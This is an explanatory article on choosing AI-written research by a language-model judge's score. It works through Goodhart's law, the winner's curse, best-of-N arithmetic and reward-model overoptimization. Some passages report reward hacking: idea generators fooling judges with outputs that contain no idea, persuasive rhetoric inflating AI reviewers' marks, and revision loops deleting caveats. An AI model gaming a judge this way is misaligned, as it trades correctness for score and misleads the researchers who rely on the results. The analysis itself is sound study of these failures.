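# Persuasiveness versus correctness when research is selected by a language-model judge's score

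## What does it mean to select research by a judge's score?

Automated research systems use large language models, the software behind chatbots, for some or all of the work of science, including proposing hypotheses, writing and running the code for experiments, and writing up the results. An idea takes seconds to generate and a complete paper takes some hours, so a system usually produces far more than its users could read, let alone test. The work therefore has to be filtered, very often by another language model that reads each piece and gives it a score. The system then keeps the highest-scoring pieces, revises them to raise their scores, or trains on the scores.

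A *language-model judge* is a language model whose scores help to choose among *candidates*, which may be ideas, results, answers or papers. When the candidates are research papers, the judge is also called an *AI reviewer*. Its score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that is wanted, which here is *correctness*. Correctness means whether a candidate's claims hold, as settled by a check independent of the judge, such as an experiment, a test suite or a known answer. For example, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) compared a model's answers to school arithmetic problems with right answers that the judge never saw. *Persuasiveness* means the features of a text that raise a judge's score without bearing on whether the text's claims hold.

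### What the judge reads

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments, writes a machine-learning paper and passes the PDF to a built-in AI reviewer. The reviewer's instructions include the guidelines that the NeurIPS conference gives to human reviewers. The reviewer produces five independent reviews, with marks for soundness, presentation and contribution and an overall mark from 1 to 10. Another model call, in the role of the conference's area chair, merges the five reviews into one decision. The team used the marks to compare versions of the system that ran on different models or with different amounts of compute.

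They validated the reviewer against real accept-or-reject decisions at another conference, ICLR. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 69%, close to the 66% for human reviewers in an earlier consistency experiment. This makes it reasonable to treat the score as a forecast of reviewers' decisions. But human reviewers, like the model, form their opinion by reading the paper, so agreement with them does not show that its results are right. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which applies the same reviewer to text extracted from its own papers, also warns that the score is a proxy for the quality reviewers would perceive and does not prove correctness.

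A judge of this kind has no access to reruns, raw data, future replications by others, or a record of what the authors left out. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) gives the example of a study that planned 24 runs, of which 20 succeeded. A judge that reads only the 20 reported results may find no inconsistency in them.

They also planted eight faults in packages of study records and showed the packages to 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When the fault left a contradiction in the package, such as unequal budgets for the methods being compared, 16 to 18 of the models flagged it. Few models flagged missing information. Two noticed that the package didn't state how the data had been split, and one noticed that a file of required measurements was missing. No model declared a faulty study clean, since the instructions allowed them to abstain, and eight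 faults devised by the researchers themselves are a small sample. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a reader has to know what the plan required to notice that something is missing, but not to notice a contradiction.

### Why there is no test suite for research

Software is much easier to judge. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a computer can run the tests thousands of times a day. Fluent prose has no effect on automatic checks like these. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which run the programs that a language model proposes and rank them by how well they perform, and to proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs mechanically.

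Waks and Glocker write that for research in general "there is nothing to call". Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, give two reasons why this applies to research ideas. Nobody knows whether an idea is true until it has been tested, and how surprising it is depends on what researchers in the field already believe. So there is often no answer yet to compare an idea with. Judgments made before an idea is tested can also hold up poorly afterwards. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) cites studies in which model-written ideas looked more novel than those of human experts but lost part of that advantage once people carried them out.

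Software tests do not show whether a study is valid, because they check only its code. If a program computes the right measure on the wrong portion of the data, it passes every test and the result is still invalid. Proper checks are slow and expensive. When Google's Co-Scientist system ranked existing drugs as possible treatments for a form of leukaemia, oncologists reviewed the top thirty and picked five for a first round of tests on cancer cells. Even in computing, where rerunning an experiment takes comparatively little time and money, the materials are often missing. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, the code was available for 83%, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%.

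So developers fall back on a model's opinion, which is cheap, can be used in any discipline, and is written as a review. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), an overview of the field, warns against mistaking the review format for validation.

### One weak result, written up twice

Suppose a system tests a new schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much a neural network adjusts itself at each training step. It trains the network three times with the old schedule and three times with the new one, on a single dataset. Average accuracy is 71.2% with the old schedule and 71.8% with the new. Accuracy varies between runs of the same schedule with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the standard error of the difference is 0.6 × √(2/3), or about 0.5 points. The gain of 0.6 points is barely larger than the standard error, so chance alone would often produce it.

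The system writes two abstracts for this result. The cautious one reads: "On one dataset, the new schedule scored 0.6 points higher on average over three runs. Scores vary by about as much between runs, so the difference may be noise." The bold one reads: "Our schedule consistently improves accuracy, with a gain of 0.6 points, and opens a simple route to better training."

An AI reviewer now receives each text separately. It gives both the same mark for soundness, because the method is the same. It marks the bold version higher for contribution, because that version claims a contribution while the cautious one plays down its finding. The cautious text gets 5 overall and the bold one gets 6, so the system keeps the bold one. Later somebody trains the network twenty more times with each schedule and finds a difference of 0.05 points, which shows that the cautious write-up was correct and the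 bold one was wrong. Both texts described the same experiment, so the bold one's extra point came only from how it was written.

But a sharper reviewer might notice that the bold version gives no figure for the variation between runs, and mark it down for that. Whether boldness raises the score depends on the judge, so finding out requires experiments.

A judge also shouldn't simply ignore how a text is written. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, accept that clarity and good exposition are legitimate grounds for a better review. Confident wording is sometimes right too. If the gain had been six points in every run, "may be noise" would have been the misleading phrase. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), Hongmin Li proposes that a research system should state both the claim its evidence supports and the stronger claim it does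 not support. By that standard, the invented result supports a sentence about three runs on one dataset, but not "improves accuracy". A cautious tone is not enough for calibration in this sense, because a claim full of "perhaps" can still go beyond the evidence.

The bold abstract expresses more confidence and also makes a stronger claim. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI reviewers reward confident wording, distinguishes the two. Writers lower *expressed confidence* with hedges ("may", "appears to") and raise it with boosters ("clearly", "invariably"). The substantive strength of a claim is its scope and what it asserts. "The new schedule clearly scored higher in our three runs" changes only the tone and remains true, while "consistently improves accuracy" asserts something new, which a rerun can refute. Either change might raise a score,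 but only the second makes a correct paper incorrect.

Persuasiveness is hard to isolate because it usually accompanies quality. Li, Wang and colleagues note that stronger papers often have more polished and more confident prose, so a judge that rewards such prose among ordinary papers will often be right, though for a poor reason. Telling the two apart requires comparing versions of the same paper, as in the invented case, rather than different papers. The link between polish and quality also depends on authors writing confidently mainly when they have grounds to, which a process that looks for high scores does not ensure.

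### Choosing, revising and training

*Selection pressure* is how hard a system optimizes the score. It grows with the number of candidates compared, rounds of revision or training steps.

The simplest form is *best-of-N selection*, in which a system produces N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses mainly in biomedicine, uses a more elaborate method. According to Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, it holds a tournament in which a model simulates a scientific debate over each pair of hypotheses to produce a winner. The results determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, a system used in chess in which a win brings more points the stronger the opponent. The judge has more information than the text of the hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the company's announcement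 of the tool, reports that the system searches the web and chemical and protein databases, and uses most of its computing to check hypotheses against literature and data. This information does not include the outcome of the proposed experiment, however, and Gottweis and colleagues state that the rating is "not based on independent ground truth".

Selection does not change the candidates. In the invented example, selection can favour the bold abstract only because someone or something has already written it.

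Revising against feedback removes that limit. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta for improving the text of papers. A reviewer model scores the paper on a list of criteria and comments on it, a rewriter model changes the text in response, and the reviewer scores the new version. The best-scoring version so far then goes back for another round. The criteria come from an earlier search for whatever best predicts a paper's citations, so the score is a proxy for influence and not directly for truth. Clearer papers are still useful, and human experts preferred the revised papers to the originals 79% of the time.

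The rewriter has instructions not to alter any experimental results. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means that a better score cannot come from better evidence. The safeguard would also not be enough in the invented case. If the reviewer complains that the cautious abstract leaves its significance unclear, the rewriter can delete the sentence about noise without changing any numbers. The score then rises from 5 to 6, and the loop keeps the new version.

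Training on the score goes further, because it changes the model that writes the candidates. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a generator of research ideas this way, using scores from a judge that works from a checklist. If the judge rewarded bold abstracts, that style would appear in everything the trained model writes, including work that no judge scores. The older practice is to train on a *reward model*, which has learned from people's choices to predict which outputs they prefer. The familiar danger is *overoptimization*, which means optimizing a proxy so far that the quantity it stands for stops improving or falls. Idea generators already show a related but cruder problem. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports many kinds of cheating on the score during training, including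 outputs that contained no idea and led the judge to supply one in its own reasoning.

A system can come under the same kind of pressure while the model's parameters stay fixed. A developer can tune the *harness*, the prompts, roles and selection rules that turn the model into a research system, to a score. Yang and Shi did this deliberately. Their harness settings included whether to retrieve literature, whether to split the work among a gap finder, an innovator and a critic, how many claims to draft, how to select which ones to keep, and a written strategy of up to 150 words. An optimizer model read the scored records of earlier runs and proposed three changes in each of three rounds. Yang and Shi tested each change by having a judge rate the resulting hypotheses for novelty and quality. The resulting harness earned higher ratings but produced fewer true claims.

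### Measuring the difference

Yang and Shi could count true claims because they had confined the hypotheses to questions whose answers stood in a complete table of results. The share of proposed claims that turn out to be true is the *precision*, and no judge enters into it. Two further measures compare the judge with the truth. Suppose a system puts out 100 answers, of which 30 are correct, and the judge accepts 27 of the correct answers and 35 of the 70 wrong ones. The *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong candidates that the judge accepts, is 35 in 70, or 50%. The *judge-truth gap* is the share of selected outputs that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct: 62% minus 30%, or 32 percentage points. Zhou shows that the gap always splits into two parts:

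gap = (1 − c) × FPR − c × FNR

Here c is the share of outputs that are correct, FPR is the false-positive rate, and FNR is the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects. In the example, the gap is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.32. The two kinds of error have opposite signs and can cancel, so a judge with a gap of zero may still be wrong about many answers.

A judge can still be useful when the gap is large. Of the 62 answers that the judge accepted, 27 were correct, so putting forward only those 62 would have raised the system's precision from 30% to about 44%.

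## Why does choosing the highest score favour persuasive work, and how does this grow with the number of candidates?

Best-of-N selection is more demanding of a judge than sorting answers into accepted and rejected, because it keeps only one of 16 or 1,000 candidates. Whatever raises a score to the very top therefore determines which candidate is kept.

As the number of candidates grows, the winner's correctness can rise more slowly than its score, stop rising, or fall. These outcomes roughly match the benign, weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law defined in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The winner's score rises in all three cases, so you can't tell from the scores alone which is happening.

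### A model of the score

A small model makes the effect easy to calculate. Let a candidate's score be

S = aV + bP + noise

V is validity, the degree to which the candidate's claims hold up, and P is persuasiveness. The weights a and b set how strongly the judge responds to each, and the noise is the part of the score that would change if the judge read the same text again. V, P and the noise follow normal distributions (bell curves) and are measured from their averages, so a candidate with V = 0 has average validity for the pool.

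Under best-of-N selection, the winner's validity is on average

V of the winner = corr(V, S) × sd(V) × m(N)

where corr is the correlation, sd is the standard deviation, and m(N) is the average size of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for a single draw, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000.

By the definition of m(N), the winner's score is m(N) standard deviations above the average score. When two normal quantities have a correlation of 0.4, candidates one standard deviation above average in one are, on average, 0.4 standard deviations above average in the other. Multiplying m(N) by the correlation therefore gives the formula, and replacing V with P gives the winner's persuasiveness. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, derives the formula for language-model judges and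 restates it as follows: selecting by the judge's score achieves a fraction corr(V, S) of the improvement that a perfect judge would achieve.

### Correctness rises more slowly than the score

Suppose that V, P and the noise each have a variance of 1 and are independent of one another, and that the judge gives persuasiveness twice the weight of validity (a = 1, b = 2). These values are an illustration and not an estimate for any real judge. The variance of the score is then 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. Its correlation with validity is 1/√6, or 0.41, and its correlation with persuasiveness is 2/√6, or 0.82. The winners look like this:

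| Candidates (N) | m(N) | Winner's score | Winner's V | Winner's P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.52 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 4.33 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.14 | 1.02 | 2.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.94 | 1.32 | 2.65 |

The winner of 16 candidates is clearly more valid than a random candidate, but its gain in persuasiveness is twice its gain in validity. The difference between the two gains widens from 0.42 with four candidates to 1.32 with 1,000. Whatever the number of candidates, persuasiveness accounts for two thirds of the winner's lead in score, validity for a sixth, and a lucky reading by the judge for the remaining sixth. The judge applies the same weights throughout, so the difference widens because there are more candidates to choose from, not because the judge gets worse.

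The growth of m(N) slows quickly. Going from 16 to 32 candidates adds 0.30, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only about 0.20. Doubling the gain from 16 candidates would take nearly 3,000 candidates. Textbooks often approximate m(N) by √(2 ln N), which has the right shape but is too high at practical sizes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) notes that this approximation gives 1.67 for four candidates, where the true value is 1.03. For 1,000 candidates it gives 3.72 instead of 3.24. The formula (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), is much closer.

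How much a judge helps with selection depends on how well its scores correlate with quality among the candidates competing with each other. Landesberg tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, with four responses to each prompt and GPT-5 as the judge. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores for quality across all the responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from some prompts drawing better responses than others, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to one prompt. The formula predicts that the judge would capture 27% of the possible improvement, and the judge actually captured 21%.

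Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties, since the judge used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. The reference in this test was a quality score, which doesn't directly measure correctness. But on 512 mathematics problems with right or wrong answers, the correlation within a problem was 0.30 and the judge captured 30% of the possible improvement, as the formula predicts. A judge that separates good papers from bad ones across a whole conference may therefore still be poor at choosing among sixteen drafts from one system.

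The correlation between score and validity is also weaker among the highest-scoring candidates. In the worked example it is 0.41 across all candidates but only 0.18 in the top-scoring tenth, because those candidates all needed a high total and reached it in different ways. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, with normal variables, the correlation goes to zero as the score threshold rises, even though the average validity of the candidates above it keeps increasing. Anyone who tests a judge on a broad sample will therefore overestimate how well it ranks the finalists.

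### The winner's curse

The winner of 16 in the table has a score of 4.33 but a validity of 0.72. This overstatement comes entirely from choosing the highest score. With a = 1 and persuasiveness independent of validity, the score is an unbiased estimate of validity, because candidates of any given validity get scores that average out to that validity.

Auction theorists have long called this the *winner's curse*, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the object was worth. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens whenever someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

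*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to an average overestimate of zero or more. An option's overestimate is its estimate minus its true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the option with the highest true value, and its true value is at most as high, so its overestimate is at least as large. Which option is really best doesn't depend on the errors in the estimates, so the best option's overestimate averages zero.

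In Smith and Winkler's examples, if three options are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce this overestimate. When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation of the error apart, it averages 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives this figure in place of the original article's 0.22, which came from a mistake in the simulation. The effect of selection is also smaller when the options share errors. For example, a judge that is equally generous to every candidate inflates all the scores but doesn't change which one wins.

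Hu and Tang measured the curse in systems that improve themselves. Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and the system adopted the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of test questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

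Their scores came from answers marked right or wrong, so the error depended on which questions happened to come up, and adding questions reduced it. But part of a judge's error comes from the text itself. Averaging several readings of a confident abstract reduces the noise but not the effect of its persuasiveness on the score. If the system in the worked example averaged five readings of each candidate, the variance of the noise would fall from 1 to 0.2, but the validity of the winner among 16 candidates would rise only from 0.72 to 0.77.

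Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with a stronger pull for less reliable estimates. In the worked example, this means dividing the score by six, which turns 4.33 into the correct 0.72. The correction removes the disappointment but does not change the selection, because dividing every score by six leaves the same candidate in first place. Landesberg proves more generally that no recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can change the winner, apart from how it breaks ties.

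The curse therefore concerns the winner's score and doesn't imply that the choice was bad. In the table, the winner's score overstates validity more as N grows, but taking the highest score is still better than picking at random.

### Correctness stops rising

Many judges accept or reject each candidate instead of giving it a fine-grained score. Suppose 30% of the candidates are correct, and the judge accepts 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Given N candidates, the system picks one at random from those the judge accepts, or from all N if the judge accepts none.

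With a single candidate, the judge accepts 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46% of what the system puts forward, and 30% of it is correct. With more candidates:

| Candidates (N) | Winners accepted | Winners correct | Judge-truth gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 30.0% | 16.0 |
| 2 | 70.8% | 34.2% | 36.6 |
| 4 | 91.5% | 37.7% | 53.8 |
| 8 | 99.3% | 39.0% | 60.3 |
| 16 | 100.0% | 39.1% | 60.9 |

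Approval climbs to nearly 100% because the system needs only one accepted candidate, and the chance that the judge rejects all 16 is 0.54¹⁶, or about 1 in 19,000. Correctness levels off because the judge only accepts or rejects, which gives the system no basis for choosing among accepted candidates. However many candidates there are, correctness can't exceed the share of accepted candidates that are correct, which is 0.18 / 0.46 = 39%.

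The share of winners that are correct would rise if the judge's acceptance rate for correct candidates were a larger multiple of its rate for wrong ones. The odds that a candidate is correct start at 3 to 7. With acceptance rates of 60% for correct candidates and 40% for wrong ones, the odds for an accepted candidate are 1.5 times higher, or 4.5 to 7. For 90% of winners to be correct, the multiplier would have to be 21, so a judge that accepts 60% of correct candidates would have to accept fewer than 3% of wrong ones.

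Zhou shows that the judge-truth gap can never exceed the share of outputs that are wrong. With 16 candidates, the example almost reaches this limit, since 60.9% of the winners are wrong and the judge accepted nearly all of those. The judge's false-positive rate is still 40%, the same as with a single candidate, but among the wrong candidates, selection picks those that happen to pass.

Software has the same problem when the tests are incomplete. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that generate programs until one passes the unit tests, using two standard sets of programming tasks whose tests cover only part of what a correct program must do. Generating more programs can't lower the probability that a program which passes is wrong, so extra attempts can't raise accuracy past a certain limit. Even with unlimited attempts,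 a weak model can't match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. One reason to expect a low number is that later attempts go to the tasks on which nothing has passed yet. These are mostly the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

The example holds the acceptance rates fixed, but in practice they depend on the generator. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass fixed checks more often, and recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the generator changes. Stronger generators also produce correct candidates more often, so the ceiling could rise or fall.

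A finer scale than the crude verdict doesn't always remove the ceiling. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) mention research papers among the things people select by a measure. They analyse a goal that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and a measure that adds an error whose probability declines exponentially with its size. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value of the selected candidates rises, then levels off below 1. Beyond a certain score, even a perfect candidate needs a large error to clear the bar. With this kind of error, raising the bar further makes excellent and mediocre candidates rarer in the same proportion, so the mix above the bar stays the same.

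Research judges fall somewhere between the cases in the two tables. An AI reviewer's overall mark from 1 to 10 allows more grades than a verdict, but many candidates can still tie for the top mark, and the choice among them is then random. The judge may also find it harder to choose from a group than from a pair. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents by adding four to seven faulty runs to a verified one. The judges gave the verified run the highest score less often than separate comparisons with each faulty run would suggest, especially when the faults lay in the process and the judge had to follow several long records. Some decline is expected from arithmetic alone, since a judge that got each comparison right 80% of the time, independently, would place the verified run above all of five faulty ones only 33% of the time.

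### Correctness falls

The calculations so far assumed that persuasive candidates are as likely to be valid as any others. If V and P instead have a correlation of −0.7, with everything else unchanged, the covariance of validity with the score is 1 + 2 × (−0.7) = −0.4, and the variance of the score is 6 − 2.8 = 3.2. The correlation between validity and the score is then −0.4/√3.2, or −0.22. The winner of 16 candidates has an average validity of −0.39, which is worse than a random pick, and the winner of 1,000 has −0.72. Selection still raises the score, and with 16 candidates it raises persuasiveness by 1.28.

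The judge in this example values validity. If two papers are equally persuasive, it prefers the more valid one. But a candidate with a high score usually got it from persuasiveness, and persuasive candidates in this pool tend to be less valid. The general condition for validity to fall is

corr(V, P) < −(a × sd(V)) / (b × sd(P))

With the weights and variances used here, the threshold is −0.5. At −0.3, validity still rises, by 0.32 for the winner of 16.

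The threshold moves towards zero when the candidates differ little in validity, which is quite common. If a system writes up one experiment sixteen times, the versions share the same evidence and differ mainly in wording and in how much they claim. With sd(V) at 0.25 instead of 1, a correlation below −0.125 is enough for validity to fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi's analysis of normal variables agrees with this. They assume that the goal varies more than the error in the measure, and under that assumption the goal always rises with selection. The goal can fall only if the error varies more, as it does in the worked example, where the error (persuasiveness and noise together) has a variance of 5 and validity has a variance of 1.

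Persuasive candidates tend to be less valid because the choices that make a paper impressive often make it more likely to be wrong. A bolder claim is more impressive but also easier to refute, as with the two learning-rate abstracts.

Surprising claims are also less likely to be true before any experiment is run. Suppose an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. A positive result makes a hypothesis 94% likely to be true if it had a 50% chance beforehand, but only 46% likely if it had a 5% chance. The evidence would look equally good in a paper on either hypothesis, and a judge that gives marks for novelty will prefer the paper on the less likely one.

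All this is plausible, but it doesn't always hold. If more polished work in the pool also tends to be better, the correlation is positive. At +0.5, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates gains 1.25 in validity, compared with 0.72 when polish and quality are independent. Yang and Shi's harness earned higher ratings while producing fewer true claims, which shows that validity can fall in practice.

Selection can even create the negative correlation. In the pool where validity and persuasiveness are independent, the two have a correlation of about −0.45 among the highest-scoring tenth of papers, because a paper with little validity needed a lot of persuasiveness to get in, and vice versa. Selecting again from this tenth by the same score still raises validity, but a second judge that gives persuasiveness a much larger weight could pick papers that are less valid than the tenth's average.

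When choosing the highest score already lowers validity, reducing noise in the scores lowers it further. In the pool with a correlation of −0.7, averaging five readings of each candidate lowers the validity of the winner of 16 from −0.39 to −0.46. This happens because the average more precisely measures a quality that, in this pool, tends to be higher in less valid work.

Repeated revision can lower correctness even if the score depends only on validity and luck. Hu and Tang describe a loop in which every proposed change does the same small amount of harm. A noisy test will sometimes score one of these changes as an improvement, and the loop then adopts it. Each adopted change therefore comes with a reported gain but lowers true performance. Such mistakes become more frequent when each round compares more candidates, and rarer when the test has more questions. In best-of-N selection from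 a fixed pool, by contrast, the same kind of noise only slows improvement.

The assumption that most changes do harm has some support. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would have replaced. The predicted decline appeared in their exploratory runs but not in their larger preregistered study, so its practical importance is uncertain.

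### Rare, large errors

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. A score five standard deviations above average turns up about once in 3.5 million draws, and one six above about once in a billion. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values instead declines more slowly than any exponential function, as it does for city sizes and large fortunes.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the weight of the error's tail can determine whether selection works at all. They model the score as true value plus an independent error, keep only the candidates that score above a threshold, and raise the threshold without limit. If the error has a light tail (somewhat lighter than exponential) and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining candidates also rises without limit. If the error has a heavy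 tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the remaining candidates end up no better than average, a result they call "catastrophic Goodhart".

If the judge's errors are normally distributed, a very high score is much more likely to come from a candidate that is fairly good and fairly lucky than from one that is average and extraordinarily lucky, so high scores indicate some quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score more often comes from a single enormous error, and the candidate's true value hardly affects whether it reaches that score.

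To see how this could look in research, suppose that in the earlier pool, where validity and persuasiveness are independent, one text in a thousand contains something the judge misreads so badly that it adds 20 points. Any such text wins. With 16 candidates, fewer than 2% of pools contain one, and the flaw lowers the winner's average validity only from 0.72 to 0.71. With 100 candidates, average validity rises to 0.93. With 1,000, 63% of pools contain at least one misread text, and the winner's average validity drops to 0.56. A developer who had tested the system with up to 100 candidates would have seen only improvement.

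This flaw always adds the same 20 points, so with many thousands of candidates the choice would be among misread texts, and validity would start to rise again. With a true heavy tail, a still larger error is always possible. For errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed type, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one should be. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than about the top half may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

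There is some evidence that real judges' errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models by scoring thousands of random and model-written texts and by searching for texts with unusually high rewards. Most of the reward distributions looked approximately normal, and one was ambiguous. However, they tested only two models, and their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

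A judge that marks from 1 to 10 can't make arbitrarily large errors, so the theorem doesn't literally apply. The effect in the invented example can still occur, because it only needs a rare error larger than the usual differences between candidates. If the scale's upper limit makes the misread texts tie with the best ones, the result is the same ceiling as in the accept/reject case.

The assumption that errors are independent of true value matters as much as the tail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which selection fails even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The judge makes errors with a variance of 4 on candidates within one standard deviation of the average, and no errors on the others. Exceptionally good candidates therefore get scores equal to their true value, while middling candidates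 sometimes score far above theirs. Under strict selection, nearly all the winners are middling, and their average true value can't exceed 1 however many candidates the system compares.

The error in a judge's score could easily depend on a paper's true quality, if the judge reliably recognizes excellent and hopeless papers but guesses about the rest. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between error and true value also explains why others have seen true quality fall when they optimized against reward models, even though the tails looked light.

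## How far does the comparison with reward-model overoptimization hold?

The most careful early measurements of a proxy failing under selection come from chatbots, whose developers optimize answers for the score of a reward model trained on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far this optimization can go before the answers get worse, and fitted curves to the results. Whether those curves are relevant to research selected by a language-model judge depends on what produced them.

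### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, and treated its score as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. On 90,000 of the pairs, they trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3 language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

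To express selection pressure as a number, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the system's outputs before and after optimization. It is the average, over the optimized system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. For best-of-N selection it depends only on N. A candidate that scores higher than a fraction u of the generator's outputs becomes N × u^(N−1) times as likely to be the one the system puts out. The average of ln u for the winner is −1/N, so the average logarithm is

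KL = ln N − (N−1)/N

This assumes that no two candidates tie. With ties the formula gives only an upper bound, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes. KL behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues took its square root, d, as their measure. The following curves fitted the average gold score R, which they set to zero at the start and measured in standard deviations:

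best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. Both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

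The slope of the best-of-N curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). It returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The last column of this table uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, which are invented values that put the peak at d = 2:

| Candidates (N) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
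| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The gain peaks at 0.80 with about 147 candidates. Sixteen candidates give 90% of that gain, and 1,000 give only slightly less than the peak. Because d grows slowly with N, a developer could go well past the peak without noticing much. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million candidates.

### What moved the peak

As the proxy reward model got larger, β fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from the lower β, which reduced the loss of gold score under further optimization.

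More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

The generator's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, since its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

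They also found that KL is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved the outputs much further than best-of-N selection for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy's score instead of KL.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher even after the extra length stops helping. Random error alone wouldn't explain the fall, because with independent normal noise, answers with higher proxy scores still have higher gold scores on average.

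### Later experiments

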